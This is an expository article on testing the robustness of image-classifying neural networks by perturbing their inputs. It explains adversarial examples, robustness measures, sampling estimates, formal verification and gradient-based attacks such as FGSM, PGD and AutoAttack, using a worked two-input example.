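# Testing the robustness of deep neural networks by perturbing their inputs

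## What it means to test a neural network by perturbing its inputs

Perturbation testing is a way of finding errors in a deep neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image and speech recognition. The tester starts with an input that the network classifies correctly (the *seed input*), makes a small change that should not alter the correct answer (the *perturbation*), and runs the network again. A change in the predicted class is a *flip*. A flip is a *failure* if the correct answer has in fact stayed the same.

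In a typical case from *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found a road photograph for which a self-driving network correctly output a left turn. For a slightly darker copy, the network output a right turn, into the guardrail.

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software and can read them, but a neural network learns its rules from data and stores them as thousands or millions of numbers, so inspecting its code reveals very little. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed every line of the program. Programmers would normally take that as a sign of thorough testing, but for a neural network it is almost no evidence of it.

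### From input to predicted class

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. These numbers pass through an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each layer consists of *neurons*, small computing units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies an *activation function* to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*, which feeds into the next layer.

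*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes the whole process as a chain of functions. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the operations of successive layers, the activations of layer k for an input x are φₖ(…φ₂(φ₁(x))). The output layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's activation is the score for its class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct labels.

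A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The true class is A when x1 exceeds x2, and B otherwise. Three hidden neurons compute

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and the two scores are zA = 2·h1 and zB = 2·h2 + h3. The neurons h1 and h2 do what the task requires, since they measure which input is larger and by how much. The flaw is h3. It responds to the combined size of the inputs, which has no bearing on the right answer, and it adds to the score for B.

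| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | zA | zB | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | A |
| (0.57, 0.53) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | B | A |

The network classifies the seed (0.6, 0.5) correctly. Lowering x1 and raising x2 by 0.03 each gives (0.57, 0.53). The correct class is unchanged because x1 is still larger than x2, but the network now predicts B, which is a failure. All the errors lie where x1 exceeds x2 and 3·x2 exceeds 1 + x1, a thin wedge just below the diagonal of the unit square.

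How easily a tester can find inputs that the network gets wrong depends on access. With *white-box* access, the tester can read the weights and every neuron's activation, and compute gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each input changes. With *black-box* access, the tester can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be the full scores or just the predicted class. White-box access is more useful for networks than for most software because a network is built from functions that can be differentiated. Pei and colleagues point out that testers can therefore compute gradients with respect to the input efficiently and accurately, which is not true for a typical hand-written program.

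### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by splitting their data at random, training on one part, and reporting the share of held-out examples that the network classifies correctly. The two-input network's wedge of errors covers one twelfth of the square, so the network would score about 92% on test points spread evenly over the square. That score doesn't show that the errors all lie along one side of the boundary between the classes, where a small change to a correctly classified input can produce an error.

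Real held-out sets also contain few unusual inputs. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars but goes wrong when the features "nose" and "red" occur together, as they do on a clown. A random sample of photographs contains hardly any clowns, so the error never shows up. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that test data also usually doesn't fully represent future data.

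Both complaints concern inputs that are missing from the sample. In 2013 a more surprising problem emerged that affects the ordinary inputs already in the sample. People had fooled simpler classifiers before, and by 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could get past linear spam filters by inserting innocent words. But deep networks had just begun to dominate image recognition and seemed to generalise well. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined most people's assumption that a deep network that classifies a picture correctly will also correctly classify any picture almost identical to it.

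They tested it by optimisation, searching for the smallest change to a given picture that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, for several networks trained on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and for two much larger image networks. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, the changes were invisible. The researchers published altered photographs of various subjects, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches. They named such inputs *adversarial examples*.

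The MNIST figures show that a network can score well on the usual accuracy test and still fail when its inputs are perturbed. One network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons misclassified only 1.54% of held-out digits. Perturbations chosen to cause errors, with an average change of 0.065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise (standard deviation 0.1) caused no errors on the training digits, and noise three times as strong caused errors on 4.3% of them. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the network classified about half of them correctly. A tester who used only random noise would therefore have passed a network that failed on every training digit under chosen perturbations. Most of the disagreements in this field stem from this difference between random and chosen perturbations.

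Szegedy and colleagues tested whether overfitting to one training set could explain the result. They split the MNIST training data into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each. Digits perturbed to fool a network trained on the first half caused 5.9% errors in a network trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The effect is much weaker when the perturbations are transferred to another network, but it clearly isn't specific to one set of weights.

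Simpler models are vulnerable too. In the same experiments, a plain linear classifier fell to zero accuracy at a similar average distortion, 0.062. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes more broadly that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the 2013 paper with first observing the phenomenon empirically and lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations since.

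Szegedy and colleagues guessed at how a network can generalise well and still fail right next to almost every input. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a random test set almost never contains one, and yet lie close to every point, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how often such inputs occur. Their experiments show that a search can find these failures, but not that a user would run into one.

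### The oracle problem

To count a flip as a failure, the tester has to know the right answer for the perturbed input. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work and defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The ideal oracle, "ground truth", always gives the right answer, but nobody has one except in trivial cases. Otherwise, testers can hope only for a partial oracle, which gives the answer for some inputs. Failing that, a person has to check the outputs by hand.

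The problem is severe for learned classifiers. We train a network to recognise cars because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show one. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that an image classifier has no specification in the usual sense, because the standard it should meet is human perception. Human labels are slow and expensive to obtain, and no team of labellers could keep up with a test generator that produces thousands of new inputs an hour. In some fields, even experts struggle to supply labels. Pei and colleagues give the example of malicious software, which security professionals have trouble recognising without running it.

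Software engineers had already found two ways round the problem, and testers of neural networks took over both.

*Metamorphic testing* uses the tests a program has passed to create new ones. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers throw away passed tests, although these still hold useful information. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between two towns has length 34. On a large map that is very hard to verify. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must also have length 34, so the tester swaps the two towns and runs the program again. If the lengths differ, the tester has found a bug without knowing the correct length. The required connection between the two outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. Another of their examples looks even more like perturbation testing. A faulty search program correctly finds 25 in the list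 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but misses the neighbouring values 18 and 40 when the tester searches for those instead.

For a classifier, the usual metamorphic relation is that the class should stay the same after the change. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes such relations as substitutes for an oracle, which is right, though the substitute rests on an assumption. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each input is surrounded by a region in which every point has the same true class, and the user has to specify that region. If the user makes it too large, some changes in the network's output will be correct because the true class has changed too. The relation is also only a partial oracle, since a useless network that output A for every input would pass every such test.

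*Differential testing* runs several programs on the same input and compares their results. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, fed the same automatically generated programs to several C compilers and looked for cases where the results differed. Each difference was a possible bug, and a person examined only those cases. With classifiers, the tester gives one input to several networks trained for the same task. If two of them predict different classes for an input that has a single right answer, at least one must be wrong.

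*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that a disagreement does not show which network is wrong. When Pei and colleagues needed labels for retraining, they used the majority's prediction, assuming that most networks are more likely to be right than one. The more serious limitation is that the test misses a mistake that all the networks share, because they do not disagree. For example, suppose a second two-input network lacks h3. At (0.57, 0.53), it predicts A and the first predicts B, so the tester has a disagreement to investigate. If the second network had also acquired h3, both would predict B and the test would pass. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor issue in practice, since developers usually build and train their networks independently. The transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because networks trained on separate data still misclassified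 many of the same perturbed digits, although two networks that are both wrong may still disagree.

Testing with a metamorphic relation requires only one network, but the tester must be confident that the perturbation has preserved the right answer, which is easiest when the change is tiny. Differential testing requires several networks with different weaknesses, but it allows large, visible changes, such as altered lighting or a patch of dirt on the lens, without anyone having to confirm the correct label for each result.

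### The four parts of a method

Every perturbation testing method must specify the seed inputs, the permitted perturbations, the guidance signal and the oracle. The *guidance signal* is the quantity that the test generator tries to raise or lower when it picks the next perturbation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The generator draws a seed, alters it, measures the signal, and uses the measurement to decide which seeds to alter next and how. It stops when the signal reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

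If the seed in the two-input network is (0.6, 0.5) and each input can move by at most 0.03, the permitted inputs form a small square around the seed. The limit of 0.03 is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. Since x1 stays above x2 throughout the square, the metamorphic relation holds and the right answer is always A. The generator can use the difference zA − zB as its guidance signal and try to push it below zero. Without any signal, a random draw from the square finds a failure about once in 54 attempts. That rate is tolerable with two inputs, but an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the noise experiments showed that undirected search can then end without finding a failure.

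The outcome depends on the settings as much as on the network. With a budget of 0.02, no search finds a failure from this seed, because the network is correct throughout the smaller square. With a budget of 0.06, the square includes (0.54, 0.56), where x2 is the larger input and the network correctly predicts B.

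## How robustness to perturbation is measured

At the seed (0.6, 0.5), the two-input network withstands a budget of 0.02 but not one of 0.03. A tester can measure robustness in three ways: the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a flip, the share of test inputs that survive every perturbation within a budget, or the share of random perturbations that cause a flip. Researchers call all three "robustness", but which of two networks is more robust can depend on the measure.

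### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ, one for each number in the input. Testers usually measure its size by one of two distances:

- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance

The step from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.57, 0.53) has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 0.042.

An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel, while an L2 budget limits the overall size of the change and lets the tester concentrate it in a few pixels. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, here scaled from 0 to 1. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, every pixel can become 0.1 lighter or darker, which gives an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but no pixel can go from black to white. An L2 budget of 2.8 allows the same faint change to the whole picture, but also allows seven pixels to go all the way from black to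 white. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the distance and the pixel scale, which is often 0 to 255.

### Smallest flip, robust accuracy and flip rate

Let F(x) be the class that the network predicts for x. The *smallest flip* of a seed is

d(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) }.

It is also the seed's *safe radius* (or robustness radius), since no closer input changes the prediction. In the two-input network it is easy to calculate. Near the seed, x1 exceeds x2 and their sum exceeds 1, so the score margin is

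zA − zB = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3·x2 + 1.

The margin is 0.1 at the seed, and the network predicts B once it drops below zero. If each input can move by up to r, lowering x1 by r and raising x2 by r reduces the margin the most, by 4r. The smallest L∞ distance to the boundary is therefore 0.1/4 = 0.025, at the point (0.575, 0.525). In L2 distance, the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, at (0.59, 0.53), and its length is 0.1/√10, or about 0.032. The scores tie at both points, and any further step in the same direction flips the prediction. A perturbation budget of 0.03 is therefore large enough to flip the prediction in L∞ distance but not in L2.

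*Robust accuracy* describes a whole test set. For n test inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ,

RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of xᵢ for which F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ tried with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An input that the network gets wrong before any perturbation counts against it. Ideally, testers would try every possible δ, but they usually try only those produced by an attack, which is a search for a δ that flips the network's answer, often guided by the gradient of the loss. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks trained in different ways. One of them, trained with extra weight on the worst of its random perturbations, kept 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) under a common gradient attack, but had zero accuracy under another attack.

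The *flip rate* replaces the search with chance. The tester draws δ from a stated distribution, for instance uniformly from all perturbations within the budget, and asks how probable a flip is:

FR(x, ε) = P( F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) ).

Many papers report 1 − FR instead and call it *probabilistic robustness*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places it between ordinary average-case training and worst-case training, because it requires correct answers on most perturbations rather than all.

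For the two-input network, the L∞ budget limits perturbed inputs to a square of side 2ε around the seed. When ε is between 0.025 and 0.05, the inputs whose label flips fill a triangle in one corner, with area (4ε − 0.1)²/6. Dividing this by the area of the square gives FR = (4ε − 0.1)²/(24ε²).

| L∞ budget ε | Does a flip exist? | Flip rate | Random draws needed for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
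| 0.02 | No | 0 | – |
| 0.03 | Yes | 1 in 54 | 161 |
| 0.04 | Yes | 3 in 32 | 31 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 1 in 6 | 17 |

All of these flips are failures, because the square only touches the true class boundary, at a single corner, when ε reaches 0.05.

### Why the measures disagree

At ε = 0.03 a failure exists, but a tester who makes 50 random draws will miss it 39% of the time. The odds of finding a failure get far worse with more inputs. For example, a score might depend equally on each of 784 pixels, changing by one unit when one pixel moves by ε. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 784 units. If every pixel moves at random between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically around 16 units. If it takes 200 units to flip the classification, a search will easily find a way to do it, but random draws practically never will. Real networks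 are more complex but show the same pattern. In *PRBench*, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 (a standard image network of 18 layers) classified 94.85% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and none under AutoAttack, a bundle of strong attacks. Under uniform random perturbations of radius 0.03, it kept its correct answer 97.64% of the time.

Worst-case and probabilistic measures can also rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a second network's margin near the same seed is 0.528 − x2.

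| Measure at the seed (0.6, 0.5) | First network | Second network | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L∞ flip | 0.025 | 0.028 | Second |
| Smallest L2 flip | 0.032 | 0.028 | First |
| Flip rate at L∞ budget 0.03 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 30 | First |

The first network's flips start closer to the seed in L∞ distance but fill only a small corner of the square, while the second network's start farther away and fill a strip along a whole edge. The two smallest-flip rows also rank the networks differently, so the result can depend on the choice of distance even when the tester cares only about the worst case.

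Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains a real pair like this. One ResNet-18, trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version, scored 48.4% under AutoAttack. Another, trained on attacked pictures surrounded by as many other misclassified ones as possible, scored 44.0%. Under random perturbations the order reversed at every radius tested. At the largest, 0.12, the first network kept 93.2% of its correct answers and the second kept 95.5%. The attack scores cover all test pictures, while the random scores cover only those the network classified correctly. That difference can't explain the reversal, because on correctly classified pictures alone the first network's lead under attack grows, to about 65% against 51%.

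Robustness to attacks and robustness to random noise are related, mostly in one direction. Training on attacked pictures raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to about 46% and the random score to 99.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. Training on random noise raised the random score to 99.1% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero.

The choice of measure depends on where the perturbations come from. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction is unsatisfying for many purposes because it conveys little about how common such perturbations are. They concede that it may matter more against an effective adversary. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also object that this measure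 depends heavily on the location of the seed, the input being perturbed. A seed near the edge of a large safe region gets a small radius, although most of its surroundings are safe.

The flip rate has its own weaknesses. It depends on the distribution of perturbations, which the tester chooses and which may not resemble the perturbations that occur in use. At radius 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 flipped on 53% of uniform perturbations and about 70% of Gaussian ones. An average over many seeds also hides the ones with high flip rates. At radius 0.03, that network's average flip rate was 2.4%, but about 5% of its correctly classified pictures flipped on more than a tenth of their perturbations.

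### Estimating a flip rate from samples

Nobody can calculate the area of the flip region for a real network, so testers estimate it. They draw N random perturbations, count the number of flips, k, and report k/N. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the true flip rate. With q = 1/54 and 1,000 draws, the estimate will usually fall between 1.0% and 2.7%. Getting within a tenth of the true value 95% of the time takes about 20,000 draws. The formula does not include the number of pixels, which is why sampling works on very large networks.

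If no draw produces a flip, the tester can still put an upper limit on the flip rate. The probability that a network with flip rate q produces no flips in N draws is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a limit of about 3/N. After 1,000 draws without a flip, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 0.3%. This limit applies only to that seed, budget and distribution, and it doesn't limit how close the nearest flip may be.

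Huang and colleagues turned this kind of sampling into a pass-or-fail test. The user chooses τ, the proportion of failures they will accept (the paper calls it ε, which already stands for the budget here). A network has *weakened robustness* at a seed, for a radius r and tolerance τ, if it classifies more than 1 − τ of the inputs within r correctly. The algorithm draws inputs uniformly from that region and passes the network if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold set slightly above 1 − τ. The user also limits the probability of passing a network that exceeds the tolerance and the probability of rejecting one that meets it comfortably. Huang and colleagues set both limits to 0.001. The second limit excludes networks that barely meet the tolerance because no finite sample can separate a failure rate just under τ from one just over it. A binary search over r then finds the largest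 radius that passes, assuming that the share of failures grows with the radius, which they say is usually true but not proven.

Their formula for the number of draws mistakenly uses p(1 − p), the variance of a single draw, instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For a tolerance of 1%, the printed formula gives 891 draws, while the corrected one gives about 11,000. With 891 draws, a network whose flip rate is exactly 1% passes about one time in three rather than one time in a thousand. The reported running times rise and fall with the number of draws the printed formula gives, so their experiments probably used it.

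The main comparison still holds despite the mistake. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a verifier called ERAN could mostly prove safety only for L∞ radii below 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. At a radius of 18.49, 70% of the seeds passed the sampling test with a tolerance of 0.1%. Even with too few draws, a pass at that setting is good evidence that the flip rate is below about 0.25%. Part of the gap arises because ERAN's approximations understate the true safe radius, but much of it arises because flips are so rare.

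### Estimating very rare flips

Plain sampling needs many draws when flips are rare. Estimating a flip rate of one in a million to within 10% takes nearly 400 million. Webb and colleagues adapted a technique called *adaptive multi-level splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The technique needs a score s that measures how close an input is to a flip. For s, they use the highest score of any other class minus the score of the seed's class, so a flip occurs when s reaches zero.

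1. Draw N perturbations at random and compute s for each.
2. Set a level L so that the best tenth of the sample has s ≥ L. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Record the share of the sample that reached the level.
4. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below L, so that the copies spread out.
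6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply all the recorded shares.

In the two-input network at ε = 0.03, s is −0.1 at the seed. In a large random sample, the top tenth of inputs have s of at least −0.0265. Of the inputs above that level, 18.5% are flips. That is more than a tenth, so the next level is zero and the process ends. The probability of a flip is therefore 0.1 × 0.185 = 0.0185, or about 1 in 54. If the probability were one in a million, the process would take about six rounds.

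If no flip exists, the level never reaches zero, so the loop would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum probability, and report a probability of zero.

Splitting was tested on a small collision-detection network for which exact tools had already settled 500 safety properties. Of these, 172 could be violated by some input. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172 and took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also ran on a network with about two million parameters, where it agreed with plain sampling at budgets large enough for plain sampling to work.

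Larger inputs need more random steps per round for the same accuracy. The method cannot detect failures that occupy a smaller share of the region than the minimum probability, and an adversary could still use them.

Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network during training meant to make it robust at ε = 0.1. Its flip rate at ε = 0.2 fell, but its flip rate at ε = 0.3 began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data, which a tester who measured only at 0.2 would have missed.

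### Testing and formal verification

If a tester finds an input at distance r that flips the network's prediction, the safe radius is at most r, so testing gives an upper bound on the radius. *Formal verification* gives a lower bound by proving that no input within some distance flips the prediction.

A simple way to prove that a radius is safe is to pass ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Let each input of the two-input network vary by r around the seed. Then h1 is at least 0.1 − 2r, h2 is zero and h3 is at most 0.1 + 2r. So zA is at least 0.2 − 4r, zB is at most 0.1 + 2r, and the margin is at least 0.1 − 6r. This is positive for every r below 0.0167, so those radii are safe. Given the failure at (0.57, 0.53), the largest safe radius must be between 0.0167 and 0.03. The lower bound falls short of the true 0.025 because the calculation combines the lowest h1 with the highest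 h3, and no single input produces both. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs and, when that is not enough, split the region into parts and bound each part separately.

One could instead check every possible input near the original, since a digital picture has finitely many neighbours. In their 2016 verification paper, Huang and colleagues searched a region in discrete steps and proved that the search finds any misclassification if the steps are fine enough. They call a step-by-step search of the full region impractical. If each pixel of an MNIST digit can stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

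Exact verification is NP-hard, so it probably becomes too slow in some cases as networks grow. The best evidence of what is feasible comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

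The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only one pixel may change. Another set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters that take only two input numbers. Problems in which every pixel may change are a better guide. On two networks of 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the winner proved 127 of 200 cases safe, found changes that flipped the network's answer in 33 and left 40 unresolved, with 100 seconds for each case. The organisers of that set had already removed the easiest cases. The competition's transformers, a newer and more complicated type of network, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. Even so,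 each pixel could change by only one brightness level out of 255.

Unresolved cases also make robust accuracy uncertain. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that are proven to have no flip within the budget, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, with a budget of 2/255. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of test pictures unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% unresolved. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

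Some methods estimate a lower bound without proving it, and the estimate can be wrong. Webb and colleagues criticise one such method because its "lower bound" was often larger than the distance to a known flip. Verifiers can also be wrong, because they can have bugs. Anyone can confirm a reported flip by running the network once on that input, and in 2026 the organisers re-ran every reported counterexample on the same reference software. A claim that no flip exists is much harder to check, and the organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof with it.

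## Choosing perturbations by loss and uncertainty

The most direct guide for an attack is the loss, which training lowers by changing the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. With white-box access, this takes little computation because backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the input as well as the weights.

Most classifiers use *cross-entropy* loss. A function called softmax first turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

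pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. At the seed (0.6, 0.5), the two-input network's scores of 0.20 and 0.10 give class A, the correct class, a probability of 0.525, so the loss is 0.64.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). The tester computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to every number in the input, keeps only the signs, and moves each number by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

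x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Near the seed, the two-input network's margin is x1 − 3·x2 + 1, so its gradient is (1, −3). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the loss gradient points the opposite way, (−0.475, 1.425). The step therefore lowers x1 by ε and raises x2 by ε. This direction flips the class with the smallest L∞ change, and the flip occurs once ε exceeds 0.025. With ε = 0.03, one gradient computation finds the failure at (0.57, 0.53), whereas random sampling needs 54 draws on average to find one.

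The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size, because an L∞ budget lets every input value change by up to ε. If the score is a linear function of the input, no other perturbation within the budget changes the score more. The paper demonstrates the method on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, which people can still read.

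The step is only an approximation for a deep network, but the paper argues that such networks behave almost linearly because designers choose activation functions that make them easy to train. At the same budget, a deeper MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible perturbation. It also gives a targeted version, in which the tester picks a wrong class and changes the input to lower the loss for that class.

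A one-step attack is a poor test of a network trained to resist it. In the 2014 experiments, training on FGSM digits reduced the error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. But digits perturbed to fool the original network fooled the retrained one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time. An effective direct attack should do at least as well as this, because it uses the retrained network's own weights. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports the same pattern in later work and attributes it to *gradient masking*, in which training makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the failures.

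### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. A long step can end up somewhere the gradient is quite different. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at the seed, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
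3. Move every number by a small step η in the direction of its sign.
4. Pull any number that is now more than ε from its seed value back to that limit, and any pixel outside the legal range back into it. This is the *projection*, P.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))). Despite the name, the loss goes up.

With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the two-input network's margin falls from 0.10 to 0.06, 0.02 and then −0.02, and the search reaches (0.57, 0.53) on the third step. FGSM does equally well because the gradient is nearly constant here. With a budget of 0.06, however, FGSM jumps over the wedge of errors to (0.54, 0.56), where the flip is not a failure. Taking short steps and stopping at the first flip still finds a genuine failure.

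The tester can also replace the cross-entropy loss. The *Carlini-Wagner loss* is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class:

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y.

Webb and colleagues used the same quantity to find rare flips. It uses the scores before softmax, which matters a lot for some networks.

### When gradients mislead

Multiplying both scores of the two-input network by 2,000 leaves every prediction, and so every failure, unchanged. But it raises the margin at the seed to 200, which makes the probability of class B e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't hold a positive number that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The probability of A then becomes exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero. As a result, FGSM does not move the input, and neither does PGD if it starts at the seed. A tester who relied on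 either would report that the network had become robust. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss is 2,000 times larger than before and has the same signs, so an attack that uses this loss works.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network with 79.7% accuracy, down from 81.3% on unperturbed pictures. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 41%. Dividing the scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

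A badly tuned attack overstates robustness too. Croce and Hein criticise PGD's fixed step size because it strongly affects the result and the tester has to guess it. They also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running PGD for 1,000 steps does not necessarily make it a strong attack.

If a black-box attack, which doesn't use the gradient, finds more failures than a white-box attack that follows it, the gradient is probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens networks for such problems before scoring them, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

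### AutoAttack and search without gradients

Croce and Hein proposed *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. It counts an input as a failure if any of the four changes the network's prediction.

Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, an improved form of PGD. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other divides the Carlini-Wagner loss by a difference between the network's scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, and it runs separately against nine wrong classes.

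The third attack, FAB, also needs gradients, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class instead of the one that gives the highest loss within a budget.

The fourth attack, *Square Attack*, is a black-box search. It makes a random change within the budget, runs the network, and keeps the change only if it brings the scores closer to changing the predicted class. In the two-input network with ε = 0.03, the search discards (0.57, 0.47) because it raises the margin to 0.16, then keeps (0.63, 0.53) because it lowers the margin to 0.04, and continues from there. The search still needs the scores, since the predicted class is the same after both attempts. In AutoAttack, it can run the network up to 5,000 times per input.

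Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why one attack isn't enough. Each figure is the percentage of test pictures still classified correctly, at an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
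| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

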